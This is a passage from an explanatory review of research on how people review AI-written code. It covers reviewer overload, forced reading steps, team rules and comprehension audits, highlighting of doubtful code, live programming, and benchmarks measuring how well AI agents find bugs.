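Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise conclude that human bottlenecks later in the process offset much of the gain from faster coding. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. If AI effort became 10 per cent cheaper relative to human effort, firms would therefore raise their ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5 per cent, because the two do different jobs. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use. Bugs do little harm in code that nobody uses, so a slow review queue or low demand for new apps also limits the damage.

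### Too little time or too little care?

It is hard to tell in field studies whether a reviewer trusts the AI too much or has run out of time. At the company that doubled its output, each reviewer had twice as many pull requests as before, and the typical pull request was 1.7 times as long. A reviewer who spent the same number of hours on review would have had less than a third as much time per line. Even a reviewer who distrusts AI and concentrates hard will miss more errors at that pace.

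If reviewers trusted AI too much, they should examine AI-authored changes less closely than human ones, whereas if they lacked time, they should examine everything less closely. The results from He and colleagues fit a lack of time better, since AI-authored changes drew slightly more comments than others while reviews became less thorough across the company. The median reviewer also left comments in a steady three reviews a month, which suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of time and gave the rest of the queue whatever was left.

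In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers, 56 per cent said that review drained them more than it used to, and 24 per cent disagreed. Interviewees blamed impatient code authors, who, one said, "want an approval, they don't want a review." They also blamed managers who assumed that AI had made everything quick, and targets such as merging three pull requests a week.

Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume. The busiest people may have been the first to use AI, which would hide some of its benefit. After relying on AI, 46 per cent of those asked worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

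Time pressure can lead to complacency. A reviewer with forty pull requests waiting has a good reason to rely on a bot that found nothing wrong with thirty of them. To measure how much time pressure and complacency each contribute to missed errors, researchers could plant the same errors in changes labelled as human or AI-written and give some reviewers ample time and others very little. If reviewers with ample time catch the errors equally well under both labels, a team that misses them at work probably needs smaller changes or more reviewers, and telling its reviewers to be more careful would mostly make the queue longer.

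## Forced reading steps: which kinds make people think

A forced reading step requires users to do something with a tool's output before they can use it, such as answering a question about the code or typing it out. This takes time whenever someone uses the tool, so it is worth having only if it makes people notice more. One well-known experiment shows that such steps can make people follow wrong advice less often, but there is very little evidence that they help programmers find bugs in AI code.

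### Deciding before seeing the advice

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea on AI advice about photographs of meals. Their 199 participants, recruited online, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a similar-tasting replacement with little carbohydrate, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave correct advice for three quarters of the meals. For the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the one highest in carbohydrate.

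Some people saw the advice and an explanation right away. Others had to choose their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the advice. Some answered without any AI. Each person tried two of the setups.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
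| All meals: person picked the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forced steps recovered 19 of those points. The steps did not improve results across all meals taken together, though. If three quarters of the advice was right, the figures imply that on the meals where it was right, people chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time when they saw the advice at once and about 67 per cent after a forced step. The steps therefore seem to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad.

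The three steps did not differ significantly from each other. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own answer during the 30-second wait and then compare it with the AI's, which would explain why waiting did about as well as committing to an answer. People rated the task equally difficult with and without a forced step, so the ratings don't support the alternative suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), that the steps worked by making the task harder.

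If what helps is already having your own answer, the programmer at the online shop should decide whether 31 March counts before she sees the grey suggestion. Visual Studio Code makes that harder because, by default, it adds no delay before showing suggestions. The proposal to show reviewers an AI's comments only after they have read the code themselves is based on the same idea.

The forced steps mainly made the system less convenient to use. On a five-point scale, people rated its complexity at 2.95 with a forced step and 2.64 without one. They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the set-ups they liked and trusted least.

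Buçinca and colleagues also worried that the steps mostly help people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They split participants at the median of this trait. When the AI was wrong, the rate of choosing both ingredients correctly rose from 2 to 11 per cent in the high group, but only from 3 to 6 per cent in the low group. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient to remove (from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent), so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed. The high group also liked the forced steps less.

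### Seven steps between students and AI code

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the fullest comparison of forced steps for code in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*. They recruited 82 students from one university data structures course and used a short code-reading test to form eight groups of similar ability. Seven groups had to complete a step before they could use the AI's code, and the eighth received the code with an explanation. After four tasks with the AI, everyone did two similar tasks without it.

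| What students had to do | Average score later, without AI | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.5 | Fastest, at about 10 minutes |
| Choose what the program should do next, then see that line | 58.3 | About 15 minutes |
| Put shuffled lines in order | 54.1 | About 18 minutes |
| Step through the code and predict the values of variables | 54.1 | Some found it long and strenuous |
| Type over the AI's code | Among the weaker techniques | About 17 minutes; some found it tedious |
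| Turn a plain-language outline (pseudocode) into code | No clear gain | More physical effort than plain AI code |
| Find and fix three or four errors added by the AI | Among the weaker techniques | Frustration of 73 out of 100, against 47 for plain AI code |
| Answer questions about parts of the code | No clear gain | Some understood pieces but not the whole |

The difference between 31.5 and 58.3 could be due to chance, because each group had only 10 or 11 students and scores varied widely within groups. Chance alone would produce a difference like this about one time in 17, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues had set a much stricter standard because they were making seven comparisons. They calculated that they would have needed 153 students.

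They then improved two of the techniques and tested them on 42 other students, each of whom also used plain AI code. In the next-step technique, students now had to describe the step in their own words and received feedback. In the value-prediction technique, they also had to explain what a block of code was for.

| | Plain AI code | Describe the next step | Predict values and explain |
|---|---|---|---|
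| Average score later, without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Average time with the AI's code | 8 min | 14 min | 21 min |
| Task load (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |

The technique that ranked first in the first experiment ranked last in the second, and none of the score differences were statistically significant. So neither experiment shows that any forced step teaches more than plain AI code does.

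Kazemitabaar and colleagues still favour describing the next step, because it helped students judge their own ability. Students' confidence correlated with their later scores at 0.26 with this technique, compared with 0.16 for plain AI code. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The reported significance levels fit 84 observations rather than 42, so the researchers apparently treated each student's two tests as coming from different people.

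### Typing a symbol without choosing it

The scores are too uncertain to rank the techniques, but the students' comments suggest why some steps feel like thinking and others like copying. One student who typed over the AI's code said that typing encouraged attention to small details but was "extremely annoying". Another found it repetitive. Two complained that the explanations covered what the code did but not why.

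When the programmer at the online shop writes the date filter herself, she has to choose between `<` and `<=`. If she types over a grey `<`, the AI has already chosen, and she can copy the symbol while thinking about something else. Bainbridge made the same objection to having plant operators copy readings into a log. Pseudocode can also make the choice for her. If she is given "keep orders dated from start until before end", she doesn't have to decide how to treat the last day, only translate the instruction into code. One student who worked from pseudocode described it as just following instructions.

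A question about the next step leaves the decision to the programmer. If she has to say which orders the list should contain before any code appears, she has to think about 31 March, and can then check the suggested line against her answer. Putting shuffled lines in order also requires decisions, but only about how the lines fit together, and they could fit perfectly even if one had the wrong comparison sign. Predicting values would expose the mistake only if the sample included an order dated 31 March.

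*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, describes a trial by Anthropic in which participants who asked follow-up questions and requested explanations kept their understanding of the code, unlike those who delegated everything. Because participants chose whether to ask, those who did may have been keener to learn in the first place.

These findings all concern learning. Kazemitabaar and colleagues assumed that the AI's code was correct, except where they had it add errors on purpose, and they did not measure whether a forced step helps people catch real errors. Their preferred technique could mislead people when the code is faulty, because the software uses the AI's solution to judge each answer. If that solution wrongly leaves out 31 March, the software might tell a programmer who wants to include it that she is wrong. One student complained of "constantly guessing what the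 AI was doing". Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest testing the code first and questioning people only about code that passes.

A forced step can also lead people to skip other checks. Students given plain AI code ran it an average of 3.9 times afterwards, compared with 0.6 for those who had predicted its values and 0.3 for those who had worked from pseudocode. Many had presumably seen the code run during the step and felt no need to run it again. At work, a programmer might answer the tool's questions and then skip a test that would have exposed a bug.

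### Forced steps and planted errors

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured missed errors, but in writing tasks rather than code. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing, such as a summary of a news article, and a draft based on that plan. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

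Before giving feedback, some participants had to pick a step in the plan and name an assumption behind it. Others had to say which step mattered most and what would happen if it changed or failed. Some did both, and a comparison group just clicked "Proceed".

People who named assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than those who answered the "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who clicked "Proceed", so the result does not show that naming assumptions is better than having no forced step. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so users' preferences may be a poor guide to choosing a step.

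A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses the order. Naming assumptions now more than halves the odds of judging a plan correctly, compared with no forced step. Faulty plans are also easier to judge than sound ones in this analysis, although the raw figures show the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. In that case, naming assumptions would have roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgement, and the experiment would be good evidence that this step helps. Someone with the data could check this quickly.

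For code, the closest experiment is *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), which studied 917 students in a first programming course in Auckland. Whenever the AI wrote a correct program, the software tried to replace it with a version that ran but contained a small bug, such as a loop that started in the wrong place. Students could therefore rarely finish a task by prompting alone, and usually had to read the code and repair it.

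Students edited the code directly more often after a deliberate bug than after one of the AI's own failures, and their next attempt succeeded more often. This is encouraging as training in repair, but it is little evidence about noticing bugs, because the software showed students which test had failed and the instructions included a warning that the AI was likely to make mistakes. The deliberate bugs may also have been easier to fix because they were small faults in nearly correct programs. Professionals would hardly trust a tool that regularly added bugs to working code.

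### Code that breaks when pasted

In *Do Not Copy/Paste* (2026), Olatunji, Klein and Djire propose interrupting copying with "soft barriers", which let people read an AI's code but stop it from running when they paste it.

The method needs only an extra instruction telling the model to add special characters to the names a program defines, such as those of functions and variables. Some are invisible, and others look identical to ordinary letters but come from another alphabet. Two further versions use characters that change the order of the text or delete part of it. The code looks normal in the chat window, but a student who pastes it into an editor and runs it gets an error. She then has to find the affected names, retype the code or write her own version.

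Olatunji and colleagues tested this on two standard collections of Python problems, with 164 and 974 tasks. For the problems that a model solved correctly without the barrier, they counted how often adding it stopped the program from running.

| Programs that no longer ran | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, 164 tasks | 77% | 25% | 85% | 77% |
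| Invisible characters, 974 tasks | nearly 100% | 22% | under 1% | 77% |
| Lookalike letters, 164 tasks | under 1% | 64% | 20% | 13% |
| Lookalike letters, 974 tasks | 99% | 80% | 0% | under 1% |

The barrier was unreliable, partly because it depended on each model following an odd instruction. Python also accepts letters from many alphabets in names, so a lookalike letter does not always cause an error. Neither problem is a serious obstacle, since an ordinary program could insert the characters after the model had finished. How people respond when the code fails matters more.

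The only evidence on whether forced reading steps make people think is a pilot with 18 people, who each did two short Python tasks with GPT-5.2. Participants who encountered invisible characters rated how much they had modified the code at about 4 out of 5, compared with 1 for the others. They also reported understanding the code better (4.5 compared with 3 on one task, and 4 compared with 2 on the other). They needed three to five attempts per task, while the others needed one or two.

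These results are hard to interpret because the barrier makes extra attempts and changes almost unavoidable. Participants also rated their own understanding, and the researchers did not count bugs. Someone searching for a hidden character in `start` has no particular reason to look at the `<` further along the line.

The barrier is also easy to get round. Olatunji and colleagues note that a user can ask the model for clean code, run the text through a program that removes odd characters, or retype it, which Kazemitabaar's students found tedious. Hidden characters can also confuse the screen readers that blind programmers use, and would be deceptive if undisclosed. Olatunji and colleagues present the barrier as an experiment and do not consider it ready for use. They also list gentler options they did not test, such as a tool that inserts code only after the user has summarised it or run a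 test.

### Rules for teams

Teams can impose forced steps without changing the tool. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from 76 sources, mostly articles by software practitioners. A common rule is that nobody should merge a change they can't explain. A stricter version requires the developer to explain how the change behaves normally, how it can fail, and why they chose this approach. One source describes an AI agent that quizzes the developer about the code and blocks the change until the answers are good enough.

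Tavantzis and colleagues did not test these recommendations, and the experiments cast doubt on some of them. One source tells developers to type out what the agent suggests and build understanding "through muscle memory", but similar retyping did little for Kazemitabaar's students. Another suggests working out an expected solution before consulting the AI, which has more support from the experiment with meals.

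A rule that developers must explain their changes depends on them knowing when they don't understand the code. In the experiment reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers generally said they understood generated code less well than code they had written, and their ratings agreed with the researchers' measurements. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done." So developers may well know when they have skimmed, but they might not admit it to a colleague just before a deadline.

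Limits on the size of changes make reading easier but don't require anyone to prove they have read the code. Tavantzis and colleagues quote one developer's personal rule never to generate more code than they can review in one sitting. Others recommend small pull requests. The personal rule reduces the total amount of code to read, but a developer who splits 600 lines into ten pull requests still gives colleagues 600 lines to read, and may hide a bug that appears only when the pieces work together. No trial in this literature has tested either rule, although reviewers complain about size, and 57 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they look harder for needless size or complexity in pull requests with a lot of AI code.

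The most elaborate proposal is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues designed for companies developing the most advanced AI. An auditor picks a piece of work, studies it, and calls in the people responsible at short notice so that they can't cram. In a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the gap in their understanding.

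Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work fails, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent fails, that chance drops to 58 per cent, and raising it to 99 per cent takes 90 audits. The audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but likely to miss a single badly understood change.

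Nobody appears to have tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more, and cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. But they want a failed audit to have no effect on anyone's performance review. That should encourage honest answers, though it might weaken people's sense of accountability. The threat of a paused release may be enough to preserve it.

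### Saving the friction for risky changes

People may learn to satisfy a forced step without thinking, for example by typing filler into a required box or asking another AI to answer a quiz about AI-written code. The experiments were too short to show how quickly this happens. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the students in Kazemitabaar's study spent a few hours at most. A programmer who sees the same question forty times a day for a year may respond very differently.

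People may also avoid the tool altogether. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an analysis of more than 100 studies found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. In Kazemitabaar's second experiment, 15 of the 42 students were reluctant to use the technique of predicting values, mainly because it took so long. But 87 per cent of the people in Latif and colleagues' survey said they would rather have an AI that works with them than full automation, though they may not act on that preference when they are busy.

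The usual reply to both objections is to use forced steps only for risky changes. A rough calculation with 100 suggestions, in the same mix as before, shows why. Ninety are routine, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a bug, and ten are risky, each with a 19 per cent chance. The calculation assumes that a forced step takes one minute, that a missed bug wastes an hour, and that the step raises the chance of catching a bug by 20 percentage points, about the gain in the experiment with meals.

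| Where the step applies | Time spent on it | Time saved on average | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 suggestions | 100 min | 24 min | 76 min lost |
| The ten risky ones | 10 min | 23 min | 13 min gained |
| Ten that a tool flags, six of them risky | 10 min | 14 min | 4 min gained |

Requiring a step on every suggestion takes 90 minutes on routine code and saves about one minute. If a missed bug wastes ten hours instead of one, a step on every suggestion saves more time overall than it takes, but limiting it to risky suggestions still has a larger net saving. People would also see the step less often, which might slow the habit of clicking through it.

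Teams already add checks for high-risk changes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half of the 203 developers said they required extra human review for such changes, and 63 per cent required approval or a warning before an agent took a risky action. Practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review single out logins, payments, data deletion and database changes. *Vibe Coding* describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon that required two-person review, as well as formal documentation and approval, for changes to about 335 critical systems.

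This shows that targeted steps are practical, but not that they catch more bugs. Buçinca and colleagues proposed using forced steps only where they are likely to improve the decision, but did not test the idea. The best evidence for it is indirect. In an example from Meta's engineers, the company's risk model catches 60 per cent of the changes that cause incidents, which suggests that software can identify many of the risky changes in advance.

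It would still miss the other 40 per cent, and people might read unflagged changes less closely because the tool had let them pass. The shop's date filter could easily be one of the unflagged changes, since it is one short line in a report and doesn't handle passwords or payments.

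## Finding errors without reading every line

Forced steps are meant to make people read more. Other tools are designed to help people who skim notice errors, by marking doubtful code, showing what the code does as it runs, or having another model review it.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A language model writes code one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. A tool can highlight the tokens that had a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens that a programmer would probably change.

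The 30 participants all worked for one large American technology company. Each corrected Codex's faulty solutions to three short Python problems, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. One solution had no highlights, and each of the other two had a different kind. To find out which tokens programmers would change, the researchers had first asked nine other people to correct the same solutions. The researchers then highlighted every token that at least four out of six people had edited.

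| Average | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per problem | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted. They were also faster than people with no highlights, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit.

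A low probability often means only that there were several good ways to continue. A new variable can have many sensible names, so each one has a low probability even when nothing is wrong with it. In one solution, the low-probability highlights marked ordinary keywords such as "class" and "return" but not the stray zero that the programmer had to delete. The other highlights marked the mistakes because people had already found them.

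That makes the experiment a best case. A real tool would have to learn to predict edits from the changes programmers made to earlier suggestions, and those records contain only the mistakes that someone noticed. If most programmers overlook the `<` in date filters, the tool will learn that programmers rarely edit it and leave it unmarked. Low-probability highlighting might do better on that line, since it often marked comparison signs in the experiment, but it marked correct ones too.

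The published averages don't suggest that highlighting likely edits made participants neglect the unmarked code. With highlights, participants left 87 per cent of the unmarked tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79 per cent of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed changing. When those are excluded, the averages imply that participants without highlights also left about 87 per cent unchanged.

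One solution also lacked code for a special case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people who saw likely edits highlighted left this flaw in, as did two of the 11 who saw no highlights, but these numbers are too small to show an effect. Highlights cannot mark code that isn't there. Several participants said they took a lack of highlights to mean that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". The Pittsburgh students seem to have treated text that Word had not underlined in the same way.

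*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that marks the few parts of an AI-written change that most need human attention. In a test on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem, one of the system's top five marks fell on that problem in about 10 per cent of the changes, compared with 3 per cent for Meta's existing AI reviewer. A mark on a real bug that the human reviewers had overlooked counted as wrong, so these figures may understate the system's accuracy. Even so, someone who read only the marked parts would have missed most of the known problems.

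Meta still lets a developer declare a change correct and adopt it without a colleague reviewing it first, if the system marks nothing and the change appears to match what the developer asked for. Meta has not attributed any defects to these changes, but developers reversed 0.33 per cent of them, compared with 0.17 per cent of ordinary changes. The higher rate is unexpected, because only changes that pass the system's checks qualify. But fewer than 80 developers a week were using the process, so a handful of reversals could account for the difference.

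### Watching the code run

A mistake that is hard to see in code may be obvious in the values the code produces. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues describe a Python editor they built that runs the program on a sample input and shows each variable's value beside the line that sets it. The values update with every edit, so the programmer doesn't have to add print statements.

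The researchers gave 17 people, mostly students, two problems with five AI suggestions for each. Eight people had live values, and nine had to run the code in the usual way. One problem was to find the most common pair of letters in a string of DNA, with ties going to the alphabetically first pair. None of the five suggestions for this problem was fully correct.

Three people without live values accepted a solution that mishandled ties. On the other problem, which involved a table of data, three people without live values ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions were right. Ferdowsi and colleagues count this as trusting the AI too little, although it could also mean that checking was slow. Nobody with live values failed in either way.

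For each problem separately, chance would produce such a difference about one time in five. The evidence looks stronger if we count the people who failed at least once. Five of the nine people without live values did, compared with none of the eight who had them. Chance would produce that difference about one time in 34. But the researchers did not plan this comparison, and it combines two different kinds of failure.

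Five of the eight people with live values noticed the tie because they saw two pairs of letters with the same count. People with live values also read less. On the data problem, they typically spent 14 per cent of their time looking at the list of suggestions, compared with 30 per cent for the others. This is some of the best evidence that people can catch errors without close reading, but the experiment was very small.

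Reading can also mislead. In the experiment, one person chose a faulty solution partly because its opening comment described alphabetical tie-breaking, which the code did not implement.

Live values exposed the mistake only because the sample text contained a tie. The method also needs a complete program that can run on a small example, which rules out a lot of code in large systems.

Without live values, people can still skim the code and then try out the program. Sarkar and Drosos (2025) observed this in *Vibe Coding*, a separate study from the review of the same name. They analysed more than eight hours of video of four experienced programmers vibe coding, which means building software by prompting an AI, with little attention to the code itself.

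The programmers checked the code by what Sarkar and Drosos call "impressionistic scanning". They judged a change by the size of its red and green areas (deleted and added lines), looked for familiar names, and then opened the program in a browser. One accepted many changes within two seconds. However, they were performing for an audience, and one skipped a test to keep the video moving.

Trial runs work well for visible faults, such as a misplaced arrow in a diagram. They are less reliable when a result looks reasonable but isn't what the programmer wanted. In another video, a programmer building a currency app wanted exchange rates for a range of dates but asked only for historical rates. The AI provided rates for one date at a time, and the programmer accepted this. When the programmer later asked for a date range in another part of the app, the new code again fetched rates for only one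 date, probably because the AI followed the earlier code.

A casual test would probably miss the error in the date filter too, because a long list of March's orders looks complete without the last day. A better test is to request the orders from 1 March to 1 March. No date is both on or after 1 March and before it, so the faulty line returns an empty list even if the day was busy. Testing the smallest possible range is a good habit, so the programmer can find the error this way without already suspecting the `<`.

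Automated tests can try many more cases, but someone still has to choose the right ones. A test with ten orders on random days in March would include the 31st only about 28 per cent of the time. Another option is to check that results agree with each other. The orders for March and for April should add up to the orders for both months. With the faulty filter, the separate lists lack the orders from 31 March, which the combined list includes, so the test fails even if nobody knows the correct total.

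In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted 14,446 AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in a popular benchmark of real software problems. A stricter set of tests rejected 18.6 per cent of them, which gives a sense of how much ordinary tests miss. The true share of faulty fixes may be lower, because the stricter tests sometimes require things that were not requested in the original problem report.

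### Can a machine do the reading?

The benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* measures how well AI agents find bugs in pull requests. Yang, He and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs from public projects. Human reviewers caught half of them before the project adopted the change. The other half got through, and the researchers traced each one from its later fix back to the pull request that introduced it. The agents received each project as it stood at the time and were not told that there was a bug.

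| Known bugs identified in the agent's top five comments | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that human reviewers had caught | 59% | 80% |
| Bugs that got past human reviewers | 36% | 64% |
| All bugs | 48% | 72% |

The share of bugs missed nearly halved in five months. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3. These results are strong evidence that people will soon not need to read most code, and Opus 5 already has a successor.

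Yang and colleagues nevertheless recommend skipping human review only for small changes where a mistake would do little harm. They calculate that people alone catch 50 per cent of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together catch 82 per cent. The 50 per cent doesn't measure how good people are at review, because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. They got the 82 per cent by adding the 64 per cent of missed bugs that the agent found to everything people had caught. They therefore assume that people would search just as well after seeing the agent's comments, which is doubtful given the earlier experiments. The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody has found.

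The benchmark also did not count false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, but the benchmark had only one known bug to match them against, and some of the other comments may have pointed to real problems. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to find every hidden problem can produce many spurious comments. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted only 16.6 per cent of review agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions.

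Estimates of how often models reject correct code vary widely. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. The models rejected 42 per cent of the correct programs on average, and 61 per cent when they also had to explain and fix any problems. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a replication with six models and carefully checked programs, found rates of 10.6 and 16 per cent. The proportional increase was about the same, so asking for explanations and fixes seems to make models reject correct code more often.

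Shen and colleagues tested harder cases. Three versions of Claude 5.5, run at three levels of effort, reviewed 90 AI-written fixes to Django, a popular tool for building websites. All the fixes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong.

| What the models reviewed | Faulty code accepted or bugs missed | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs with written requirements | about 1% | 11 to 16% |
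| Django fixes that had passed the usual tests | 45 to 78%, depending on the setting | 9% |
| Pull requests with a known bug (Opus 5) | 28% | not measured |

These figures are not directly comparable, partly because the usual tests had already removed the obvious errors from the Django fixes. But AI reviewers usually work under the same conditions, since most teams run their tests anyway. Suppose 167 of 1,000 such fixes are wrong, roughly the rate for Django under the stricter tests. The best reviewer would reject about 92 of the wrong fixes and, at the average rate of false alarms, about 71 correct ones. The share of wrong fixes would fall from 17 per cent before review to 9 per cent among those accepted. That would help a team, but someone would still have to check the 163 rejected fixes.

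### Shared blind spots and unstated requirements

An AI reviewer adds most to human review if it catches the bugs that people miss. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Opus 5 missed 20 per cent of the bugs that people had caught and 36 per cent of those that people had missed, so some bugs are evidently hard for both. At these rates, if people missed 50 of 100 bugs, Opus 5 would miss 18 of those 50. It would miss only ten if it did as well on them as on the bugs people caught.

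Using several models may not help much. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three independent reviews into one. The combined review was no better when the three came from different models than when they all came from the same one. The models may have missed the same bugs, although the combining agent may also have discarded some good comments.

Agents using the six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 96 per cent of reviews, but identified the bug in only 56 per cent. The agents mostly read and searched, and only 8 per cent of their actions involved running code. Descriptions could also mislead them, as the comment about alphabetical ties misled the person who trusted it. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because the comment and the pull request described what the code was supposed to do.

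Current agents would probably catch the faulty date filter, because it contradicts the comment just above it. Agents are much better at finding bugs that are visible in the changed lines than those that depend on other files or on knowledge of the project. But without the comment, a reviewer who didn't know the shop's rules could not tell whether the line was right, however carefully they read.

For 32 of the 55 wrong Django fixes, the original problem report may not have specified the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. An AI reviewer that accepted one of these fixes may have judged it correctly based on the information it had. Without these cases, the sample no longer clearly shows that more effort makes the reviewers accept fewer wrong fixes.

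Agents' detection rates were up to 25.5 percentage points lower on two large private codebases than on the public projects. Only 23 per cent of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 per cent in the public projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the public code during training. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 32 per cent of developers said that AI comments can be wrong because the AI lacks unwritten project knowledge, and 28 per cent blamed missing code or documentation from outside the pull request.

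Teams can give agents more of this information. In the same survey, 55 per cent of respondents used instructions specific to their project or team, and 46 per cent gave the AI access to other code or documentation. This could make better use of people's time than reading every line, but someone has to know the requirements, write them down and keep them up to date. An agent that relies on a wrong comment will presumably rely on an outdated document too.
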